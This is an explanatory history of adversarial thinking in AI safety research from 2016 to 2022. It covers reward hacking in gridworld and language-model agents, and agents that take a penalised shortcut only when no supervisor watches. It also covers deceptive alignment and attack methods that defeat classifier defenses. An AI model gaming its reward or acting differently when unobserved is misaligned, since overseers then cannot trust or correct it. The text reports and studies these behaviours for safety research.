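# How machine learning researchers received adversarial framings of AI safety, 2016 to 2022

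## What an adversary means in machine learning and in arguments about AI risk

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. One part of it, alignment, deals with making a system pursue what its designers intend. Some writers argue that alignment resembles computer security, because a system that searches hard enough for ways to reach its goal will find any flaw in how its designers stated it. Machine learning, which builds most current AI systems by fitting them to data, has a separate tradition of studying adversaries, in work on malware detectors, spam filters and, since 2013, image classifiers. Between 2016 and 2022, people from the two traditions engaged with each other in papers, workshops and disputes, often using the word "adversary" to mean different things.

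### Average error and worst-case error

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. Engineers usually train it on labeled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a procedure that changes the weights until the function labels most of the examples correctly. Then they measure its accuracy on a test set, a batch of examples they kept out of training. This routine assumes that all the training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, as Goodfellow (2018) told security researchers in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Under that assumption, the share of mistakes on the test set is a fair estimate of the share to expect in use.

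Three quantities can be called error. Here f is the classifier, x is an input, and y is its correct label. The notation 1{...} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over examples from the distribution.

Average error = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

Error under the worst small perturbation = E[ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

Error over all inputs = max over every possible x of 1{f(x) ≠ correct label of x}

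The average error is the ordinary test score. In the second line, the image is still chosen at random, but someone then makes the most damaging change δ to it that moves no pixel value by more than ε (epsilon). In the last line, nothing is random, and the result is 0 if the classifier is right everywhere and 1 if it is wrong anywhere. Each quantity is at least as large as the one before it, provided the small changes never alter the correct label.

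A security engineer would most like to know a classifier's error over all inputs, but this is the hardest error to measure because someone would have to supply the right answer for every conceivable input. As a compromise, researchers test small perturbations. They give a clean image's label to its near neighbors, so they can score a classifier without a person checking each altered image. Goodfellow called this setup a toy game and compared it to the fruit fly in biology, as something clear and difficult enough for basic research but not a model of real attacks.

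A low average error rate offers little protection against someone who is looking for mistakes. Suppose a classifier errs on one input in 1,000. A user who submits a single picture has a 0.1% chance of getting an error. Someone who makes 10,000 independent tries will find an error with probability 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%, and has an even chance after 693 tries. Making the classifier ten times as accurate only means that person needs about ten times as many tries. Goodfellow pointed out that an attacker who has found one failing input can send it every time, so the error rate for that attacker is 100%.

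Ordinary testing does not close this gap. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that an engineer whose tests find n failures knows that at least n inputs cause failure, but a guarantee of security requires knowing that at most n do.

### How gradients produce adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimization algorithm, rather than random trials, to find very small changes to correctly classified images that would make a neural network answer wrongly. They named the altered images adversarial examples. In one comparison, heavy random noise still left the network 51% accurate, while the far smaller changes found by optimization reduced its accuracy to zero. They described the failures as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling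 near an image almost never hits.

The gradient makes the search efficient. It is a list of numbers giving how fast a quantity changes as each of the variables it depends on changes. During training, engineers compute the gradient of the error with respect to the weights and adjust the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot give the example of an attacker who starts with a picture of an airplane, finds the direction in which the probability of "cat" rises, and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

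A linear model makes the effect easy to calculate. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose the average size of a weight is 0.01 and the attacker can change each value by 8/255, about 3% of the range from dark to bright. To reduce the score, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change reduces the score slightly, and together they reduce it by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, an image at 0.48 (62% for the first class) drops to −0.48 (38%).

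Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and a coin flip decides the direction of each change, the score typically moves by about 0.017, some 55 times less than the attacker moves it. Coin flips would produce the attacker's exact pattern once in 2^3,072 attempts, a number with more than 900 digits.

The formula behind this example (size of change, times average weight, times number of inputs) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The limit on each pixel stays put while the total effect grows with the number of pixels, so large images give the attacker more to work with. They turned the idea into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which adds to the image

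ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to x)

so that every pixel moves by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction increases the error. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong under this attack, at an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack also fooled GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, with changes of 0.007 per pixel. Practice on random noise gave almost no protection: networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on noisy digits still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the attacked ones, against 89% for a network without that training.

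They also claimed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight path from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many boundaries between linear pieces of the network, more than paths in random directions do. The explanation requires the network to be close to linear along that path, and this result shows that it is not. The attack still works on deep networks, but the reason is less clear than the arithmetic above suggests.

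### Threat models

A claim that a classifier is secure needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Goodfellow recommended writing the threat model as a game that sets out the moves each side may make and the losses each can incur, and noted that the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. For example, a burglar at a door with face recognition benefits only if the system mistakes the burglar for a particular person with access.

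An attacker's knowledge matters as much as its aims. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights but can often train a substitute model on the target's answers, find inputs that fool the substitute, and send them to the target. This can work because inputs that fool one model frequently fool another. The order of moves also matters. A defender who has already seen the attacks can train on them and usually wins, but the task is far harder when the defender must commit first and the attacker can then adapt. Goodfellow gave this as the main reason the problem remained unsolved in 2018.

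His preferred definition of an adversarial example is broader than the small-perturbation experiments suggest. It covers any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attack fails. In one of his own examples, he looked for a setting that would confuse a leading vision model and took a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which the model tagged only as "material".

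### The security argument about alignment

The longest comparison with security came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on alignment. He made it mainly in a talk at Stanford University in May 2016 and in two fictional dialogues from November 2017 between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional.

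In the first dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Amber asks why security should be a separate subject when all programmers try to stop their programs from misbehaving. Coral replies that a program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2^8,000 possible inputs, roughly 10^2,400. Suppose that 10^100 of them trigger behavior its designer never intended. If a billion inputs arrive every second, and whether an input arrives is unrelated to whether it is harmful, the universe will end before a harmful one turns up. An intelligent adversary who understands the program may still find one. Failures here are far rarer than in the classifier that errs once in 1,000. Random trials would almost never find one, so an attacker has to search using knowledge of the system, as a gradient attack does.

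Amber thinks the lesson is that programmers face clever enemies. Coral calls this almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Any process that systematically selects for certain outcomes can drive a program into states its programmer never imagined. Hostile people and powerful optimizers are both such processes, which is how the argument extends from hackers to AI.

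Coral also separates two skills within what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier named the security mindset. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them, for instance by encrypting the file that holds users' passwords. But the computer must then keep the decryption key somewhere, and an attacker may find that too. The deeper skill is to remove the assumption that needs defending. If the computer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that it can check but not reverse, a thief who reads the file still has no password. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. Its designers should make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait until a person has checked it, rather than rely on a guess about how fast it can improve.

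The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), widens the claim to any complex system that must stay robust under "strong external or internal optimization pressures". The argument about AI rests on the internal kind. Coral grants that companies can and do fix every bug that shows up in ordinary testing. The remaining holes appear only when something selects for them, and she thinks it reasonable to leave them until they turn up if the software can do no serious damage.

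For an AI system, the designers' specification takes the place of the program, and a plan that scores well for the wrong reason takes the place of the malicious input. The Stanford talk transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment* includes an example from a conference. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed giving an AI the goal of compressing its observations, because science and art both do this. Yudkowsky answered that an AI would score far higher by encrypting long runs of ones and zeros and then revealing the key, since a stream that looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing. A search for the highest score finds this flaw in the proposal without any attacker. Machine learning researchers call such a failure reward hacking when it happens in practice. Yudkowsky also challenged the assumption in ordinary testing that the cases tested and the cases met later come from the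 same distribution. He compared testing an AI and then making it smarter to sampling balls from one barrel and then reaching into another, because the smarter system considers plans that were never among those tested.

*AI safety mindset*, an essay on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published explanations of alignment, says that an ordinary engineer has to find a design that works, while a security engineer has to find one that withstands every attack. In logical terms, this adds a "for all" to a "there exists", much as the definitions of error move from an average to a maximum. Goodfellow and Papernot made a similar argument from within machine learning, without referring to superhuman AI. They argued that defense is hard because a model must give good outputs for every possible input, while models usually work well on only a small part of them.

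Yudkowsky himself limited the comparison, saying at Stanford, "Your code is not an intelligent adversary if everything goes right." The designers of an AI choose what it searches for, whereas a bank cannot choose its burglars. Arbital therefore treats an AI that does not want to do harm as the first line of defense, and containment as a fallback. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states the general rule that designers should never run a computation that looks for ways to hurt them, and compares doing so to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

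The 10^100 bad inputs in the argument are assumed, and the dialogues contain no measurements. Research on adversarial examples does include measurements, which show that models with excellent average scores have rare failures that a directed search finds quickly. These measurements don't show whether an AI system pursuing its own objective would be doing that kind of search, or whether the flaws it found would be dangerous.

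A commenter on the Arbital essay also objected that some approaches to controlling AI would fail for simpler reasons, such as making systems 100 times as expensive to run. The commenter preferred to solve those problems first and bring in the security mindset once workable designs existed, and guessed that early cryptographers would have done well to work in the same order.

### Three adversaries

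An *outside attacker* is a person or group who gains from a model's mistake, such as someone who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a yield sign. Claims about outside attackers are partly about people: who would want the error, what access they have, and how much money or effort the attack would take. A threat model is the natural place to state these claims.

An *imagined tester* is an adversary with no goals of its own. When engineers run a gradient attack on their own classifier to estimate its error under the worst small perturbation, the "adversary" is the max in a formula, used to find how bad the worst allowed input is. The result can matter even if nobody ever attacks the system, since a rare failure can also happen by accident. It can also mislead, because a weak attack misses failures that a stronger one would find and so makes the model look safer than it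 is.

In the remaining case the adversary is the *trained system itself*. The outside attacker and the tester both treat the model as a fixed object and search for inputs that break it. Here the model does the searching, and it may defeat its specification, its safeguards and the judgment of the people overseeing it. The commenter on Arbital saw two separate worries here. A system may optimize exactly what its designers wrote down, with results they dislike, or training may produce a system that optimizes something else and merely went along with the written objective during training. The commenter accepted both as real problems but thought that Yudkowsky had asserted, without arguing for it, that the second resembles working against an intelligent opponent. Someone replied on the same page that the resemblance lies in deception, because a sufficiently advanced system with a different goal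 might deliberately pass for one with the intended goal. Fixing every known divergence would then prove as little as patching every known security hole.

Evidence about one of these adversaries does not automatically apply to another. An altered photograph that makes a classifier fail shows that the worst error a tester can find is large. It shows a danger from outsiders only if someone could get that photograph to the classifier and would bother to do so, and it is at most indirect evidence about a system with aims of its own.

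## The 2016 paper that recast AI safety as accident prevention

In June 2016, a month after Yudkowsky's talk at Stanford, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper about AI failures that require neither a hostile outsider nor a superhuman machine. They called these failures accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, are not careful enough about the learning process, or make other mistakes in implementing a machine learning system.

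The definition is wide enough to include misalignment, since a system that pursues a badly written objective does something its designers never intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), by contrast, treats misalignment as a separate category for systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent, and keeps "accident" for harm that no human or machine foresaw.

### Three sources of failure and five problems

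Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes an objective function, a formula that turns the agent's behavior into reward. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where this process goes wrong. The objective may be wrong, so that maximizing it does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. It may be right but impractical to check often, so the agent has to guess from a few samples. Or it may be right and practical to check often, but the agent does damage because it learned from too little data or the wrong data.

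They illustrated the five resulting problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | Where the design goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Wrong objective | Knock over a vase because that route is faster |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Objective too costly to check | Throw away a phone along with the candy wrappers |
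| Safe exploration | Learning process | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Learning process | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office |

The vase shows why a patch for each case will not do. A designer can subtract points for breaking it, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A general penalty on change looks better:

reward for the task − λ × d(current state, starting state)

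Here d measures how far the world has moved from its starting state, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. But a robot with this objective would resist every change, including those made by other people. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the world with what it would have been if the robot had stood still. But a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. The choice of d also matters, because a spinning fan can count as either constant or constantly changing, depending on how the designer describes the world. They also considered penalizing the agent's influence, using an information-theoretic measure of how precisely its actions control its surroundings. This measure can understate the size of an effect, since a button that cuts power to a million houses counts as only one bit.

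In discussing distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues wrote p₀ for the distribution of the training data and p* for the distribution the system meets in use. One standard correction weights each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more. The correction is valid only if the right answer y for a given input stays the same, that is, if p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). Amodei and colleagues called this assumption very strong and untestable. Their goal was a model that often performs well on p* and knows when it is performing badly, whereas a security engineer would want a stronger guarantee than "often". They came closer to a worst-case standard in discussing safe exploration, where they reviewed methods that optimize the worst outcome, or limit the probability of a very bad one, instead of optimizing the average.

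### How the paper made the subject acceptable

Public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a misspecified objective. Amodei and colleagues wrote that accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They cited the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, both critics of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), described the five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems.

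Many researchers did not want to talk about advanced AI at all. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, opened an August interview with Amodei by recalling how often speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI had insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Amodei told the interviewer, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that he found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking. But as a researcher he considered it very important to stick "for now" to the kinds of systems people had already built, which would also leave the field better prepared if the more distant scenarios arrived.

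The two lead authors looked back on the paper in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation that Anthropic filmed with its founders in December 2024. Amodei recalled wanting to ground a usually abstract discussion in the machine learning of the time. Olah called the paper "almost a kind of political project". The plan was to collect problems that people already agreed were reasonable, many of them from existing literature, and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. He remembered talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. He thought the list had not held up well and that these were "not really the right problems", but that the paper had mattered as a way of building consensus.

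"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments that machine learning researchers could attempt without holding a view on superintelligence. To study side effects, they could ask an agent to move a block through a room of vases, rearrange the obstacles in every episode, and see whether the agent learns to avoid them without being told to. To study oversight, they could show an agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes and check whether it learns almost as fast as with full feedback. For distributional shift, they could train a speech recognizer on a standard dataset and try to keep its confidence scores accurate on noisy or accented speech.

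Human attackers appear mainly in a late section, which lists security as one of six related topics, along with privacy, fairness, abuse, transparency and policy. A footnote distinguishes security, which concerns attacks on a legitimate system (a criminal fools a face recognition program), from abuse, which concerns attacks carried out with one (a criminal trains a "smart hacker" to break into a website). Amodei and colleagues supported work on both but counted neither as an accident. In the same section, they credited MIRI with studying the safety of very advanced AI "at a more philosophical level" and noted that its work had not focused much on modern machine learning.

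### The agent and its reward function

Yet the paper's account of reward hacking starts with a classic security hole, the buffer overflow. A program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever lies beside it. Attackers use these overflows to take control of software. An agent that found one in its reward code could give itself an enormous score, and its objective would not distinguish this from any other way of earning reward.

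Amodei and colleagues thought that such failures had general causes beyond careless design. An agent sees only part of the world, so its reward usually depends on what it perceives, and a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop doing so once an agent optimizes for it. For example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain. The reward also has to be computed by physical hardware, such as sensors or transistors, which a capable enough agent could tamper with. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Some examples were real. An evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer, and agents were already winning video games by exploiting glitches.

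One cause of reward hacking connects the argument to research on image classifiers. Complex goals may require a neural network to judge whether the agent has succeeded, and such a network has adversarial examples. An agent searching for high scores may then reach a state of the world that the network rates far too highly. The agent acts as the attacker, but it searches through actions instead of pixel values. Amodei and colleagues described adversarial examples as one manifestation of reward hacking and suggested adversarial training as a partial defense.

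They stated the general point in the language of conflict: "the ML system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function". The agent is potentially powerful and keeps searching, while the reward function is a fixed object that cannot respond. This is very near the claim about optimization in Yudkowsky's security argument. Several of the proposed remedies try to even up the contest:

- A *reward agent* would replace the fixed formula and go looking for situations that the system rates highly and a person rates low. It would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, in a sense that Amodei and colleagues called "somewhat subtle" and did not define.
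- *Adversarial blinding* would use training to keep the agent from learning how its reward is generated, so that it could not easily manipulate the process.
- *Trip wires* are vulnerabilities that designers plant on purpose and watch. An agent that exploits one sets off an alarm and is stopped, although a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trap and do its damage elsewhere.

They also proposed ordinary security measures, such as sandboxes and formal verification, and warned that these would not catch every bug.

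Amodei and colleagues proposed a remedy called variable indifference, which comes closer to Arbital's preferred first line of defense, an AI that does not want to do harm. The agent would pursue its reward with no interest in altering the reward function or manipulating people, but the researchers had no method for achieving this. They also expected little trouble from the simple systems of 2016, whose hacks engineers could usually notice and correct.

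People who held the security view seem to have responded mainly with parallel work. In a talk from the same year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, MIRI assumed that future general AI might share many qualities with present machine learning systems. It listed six potential problems with highly capable systems, the first being that their actions are hard to evaluate, which is close to scalable oversight. But MIRI reasoned from highly capable AI, which Amodei and colleagues had set aside.

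### Which problems drew experiments

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems, and researchers later developed standard benchmarks for it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one of these, Safety Gym, in which simulated robots steer toward a goal while avoiding unsafe areas.

Work on oversight may have had the largest practical effect. In 2017 Christiano and Amodei, with four colleagues, published a method for training agents from human preferences. In the founders' conversation, Amodei called applying this kind of training to language models "the whole reason" for scaling the models up, because smaller ones were not smart enough for it. In late 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark described a memorable example of reward hacking in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game with a misspecified reward. Research on side effects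 was mostly proposed penalties and toy problems in the first year or so.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind presented the broadest early set of tests. Each test is a small world of at most 10 by 10 cells that an agent crosses one step at a time. It has a reward R, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance score R*, which records what the designers wanted. They called a task a specification problem if R and R* differ, and a robustness problem if the two are identical and something else makes the task difficult. They left out scalable oversight because it was hard to express on a grid.

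A world modeled on the boat race shows the gap between R and R*. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and every step costs 1 point. Moving back and forth over one tile therefore earns 3 × 50 − 100 = 50 points in 100 steps, as much as proper laps, without making progress around the track. Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to move back and forth in the boat race. In another world, where the reward depended on how many tomato plants looked watered, both learned to put a bucket over the agent's head, which made every plant look watered.

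### Where the gridworlds put the adversary

Leike and colleagues classified adversaries as a robustness problem. In their "friend or foe" world, an agent enters a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In one room, a friend guesses which box the agent will choose and puts the reward there. In another, a foe makes the same guess and puts the reward in the other box. In a third, the reward's location is random. If the foe has learned the agent's habits, an agent that picks the left box with probability p finds the reward with probability min(p, 1 − p). This is highest, at one half, when p is one half, so the agent's best policy is to toss a coin.

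A2C settled on a partly random policy and did almost optimally in all three rooms. In the foe's room, Rainbow randomized its choice by walking into a wall until the random moves built into its training pushed it left or right, and its results deteriorated as training phased those moves out. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) gave the agent an explicit model of its opponent and reported that this let similar learning methods reach the best possible score.

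The foe is an outsider with its own goals, but it moves rewards around and never tampers with the agent's inputs. Leike and colleagues developed a different environment, with Max Harms and others at MIRI, for the possibility that the trained system might be the adversary. In this environment, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The designers wanted the agent to take the long way every time. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues compared this to diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests, and to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates only until it is strong enough to stop. Their agents had learned from experience that the shortcut carried no penalty in some episodes, and had no such plan.

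Leike and colleagues used this sorting to argue that specification problems probably deserved more attention from safety researchers. An agent that copes better with an adversary or a changed environment collects more reward, so ordinary training pushes it to become more robust. But nothing pushes it to correct a faulty reward. This bears on the hope, discussed in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, that if useful AI systems are also potential adversaries, developers might have to solve the security problems just to make their products useful. By the gridworld paper's argument, that incentive works for robustness problems but not for faulty rewards.

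Results from newer agents partly support the prediction. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran text versions of the gridworlds on four language models without any task-specific training. On friend or foe, the two best models scored about 32 and 38 out of roughly 40. On the boat race, GPT-5-mini fell into the same back-and-forth loop as the agents of 2017, even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Training smaller models directly on the reward raised the visible score but left the hidden one flat or lower. But one robustness problem also remained hard, with all four models averaging negative scores when the layout of a lava field changed.

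Some of these results are weaker evidence of reward hacking than they look. The prompts did not describe the task, so a model might have misunderstood it. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps, its hidden score on the boat race rose from −9 to 22, still far below the 48 that another model reached with no such instruction. In the supervisor world, the models behaved unsafely, but they took the shortcut whether or not anyone was watching, so they were not exploiting the supervisor's absence. GPT-5-mini's visible score exceeded its hidden score by 14.7 points, but an agent that ignored the supervisor would show a gap of 15, because it doesn't see half of the 30-point penalties.

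### The objection from real accidents

All of this evidence comes from hypothetical robots and toy environments. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper whose references stop at 2020, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with failures of deployed systems. They attributed the failures mostly to organizations and to how people used the technology.

Their strongest case is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, which looks like a problem of safe exploration. A safety driver sat in the car to handle such failures but was looking at a phone. Managers could review drivers' behavior but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in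 2016, the driver could have overridden the automation at any moment but relied on it too much to be ready.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was Netflix, which released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations and was sued over privacy. They argued that a company may knowingly accept harm to people with less power, in which case "unintended" is the wrong word. They also pointed to harms that arise before a system makes any decision, such as badly paid labeling work and the energy used in training. Their example for oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer center spent $62 million over five years. Watson relied on published guidelines and studies because privacy law kept it from using patient records. When a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers on evidence from very few patients, Watson's recommendations stayed the same.

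These cases are not equally strong as criticisms of what Amodei and colleagues set out to do. They wanted machine learning problems that were ready for experiments, and they explicitly excluded privacy and fairness, so the Netflix case shows a limit they had already stated. Watson's failure fits their scheme better than Raji and Dobbe allowed, because the new drug changed the right answer for the same patient, making p₀(y|x) and p*(y|x) differ.

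The car crashes are harder to answer. They meet the 2016 definition of an accident, and Amodei and colleagues proposed human oversight of risky exploration, though they worried that an agent might act too often or too fast for people to judge each action. They did not consider supervisors who stop paying attention or companies that never check on them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the same complaint, listing organizational hazards drawn from past disasters, and argues that AI research still pays too little attention to safety at the level of the whole system.

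Raji and Dobbe did not examine reward hacking, which was the subject of most of the adversarial thinking in Amodei and colleagues' paper. A better safety culture at Uber might have kept the driver watching the road, but a designer could not learn from it how to write a reward that a determined agent cannot game.

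## Defenses that passed benchmarks and failed against attackers, 2017 to 2020

Amodei and colleagues had suggested using adversarial training, a defense from image classification, to protect reward functions from agents that exploit them. In 2016 nobody knew whether such defenses worked. Researchers published many of them over the next four years, usually with good scores. A small group of security-minded researchers, including Nicholas Carlini, then showed that most of the scores they checked were wrong.

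### A fixed test and an opponent who adapts

A benchmark usually consists of a fixed test set, a single score, and a ranking of methods by that score. CIFAR-10, one of the most common, contains 60,000 small color photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. In 2017 the best classifiers labeled about 95% of its test images correctly. Benchmarks like this work because the test images do not change in response to the classifiers, so they get no harder as methods improve.

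Early papers on defenses kept the routine and changed only the images. The inventors of a defense ran a published attack on their classifier, counted the attacked images it still labeled correctly, and reported the share as its robustness. But other people had designed that attack for classifiers without the defense. For any attack that stays within the size limit ε,

accuracy under that attack ≥ accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation

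Researchers who proposed defenses measured accuracy against the attacks they tested, but made claims about accuracy against the worst allowed attack, which usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly. A defense can raise the measured accuracy by removing errors or by making the attack miss them, and nobody can tell from the score which happened.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Detectors try to flag altered images instead of labeling them correctly. Six did much worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in place. Against an attacker who knew the detector and tailored the attack to it, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

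One of these detectors was a classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images produced by an attacker who was unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the new classifier directly, searching for images that also avoided the extra class. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than an undefended classifier required. On CIFAR-10, the detector did poorly even against the unaware attacker, catching 70% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 40% of ordinary images.

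### How a defense hides its gradient

By 2018 serious attackers had moved from the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, to methods that take many. In projected gradient descent, the attacker starts at a random point near the original image and repeats

x ← Proj( x + α × sign(gradient of the error with respect to x) )

where α is the size of a step and Proj pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. On an ordinary classifier, a few hundred steps usually suffice. If a defense makes the gradient useless, the search stalls and the classifier scores well, although the errors are as close to the image as ever. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the term obfuscated gradients for defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable.

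One such defense, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Most tiny changes to a pixel therefore don't change the network's input, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. At the few values where the row does change, it jumps, and no gradient exists. The inventors knew that ordinary attacks would fail here, so they wrote one for encoded images. Against that attack, a network with both the encoding and adversarial training kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

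Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps in the encoding with a smooth ramp, but only when computing the gradient. The network still classified the properly encoded image, so every error they found was real. The ramp made the gradient slightly wrong but still good enough over many iterations, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%. The encoding had made the network weaker, because the network was trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a better one.

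Randomness can hide a gradient too. One defense resized and padded each image at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice did not apply to the next. Its inventors dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging gradients over samples of those choices. Another defense, PixelDefend, first cleaned the image with a generative model. This calculation was so long that the gradient could vanish or explode during backpropagation. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem with a substitution like the ramp.

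| Defense | Dataset | Accuracy under the inventors' attack | Accuracy under the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, a large photo collection | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

These defenses came from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined every accepted defense that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access and offered no mathematical proof. Of the nine, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and beat the seventh, a defense for handwritten digits, 45% of the time. The other two, which didn't hide their gradients, used forms of adversarial training, and their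 claims held up. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same ε of 0.031. Because the survey covered every eligible paper, seven in nine is a fair measure of that year's conference.

### The adaptive attacks of 2020

Athalye and colleagues urged researchers to test their own defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed after a defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. The share of defenses that their creators tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

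Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and broke them all. Most offered no more protection than a baseline model. Every team behind the defenses agreed that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses to cover different ideas, not at random, but they reported on every defense they chose.

Most of the inventors' mistakes were in how they tested their defenses. Many had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Some had set the attack to maximize a quantity only loosely related to misclassification, so it could have failed even if it had found the maximum. One defense, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to scramble the model's gradients, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown why that fails. The attacks that worked were simpler than the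 ones the inventors had tried and used only known techniques.

No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This is a problem for rankings, which have to test every defense the same way. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) later tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether language models could do this work in place of people. Their agent broke 75% of defenses written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These results come from early 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

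### Signs that an attack has failed

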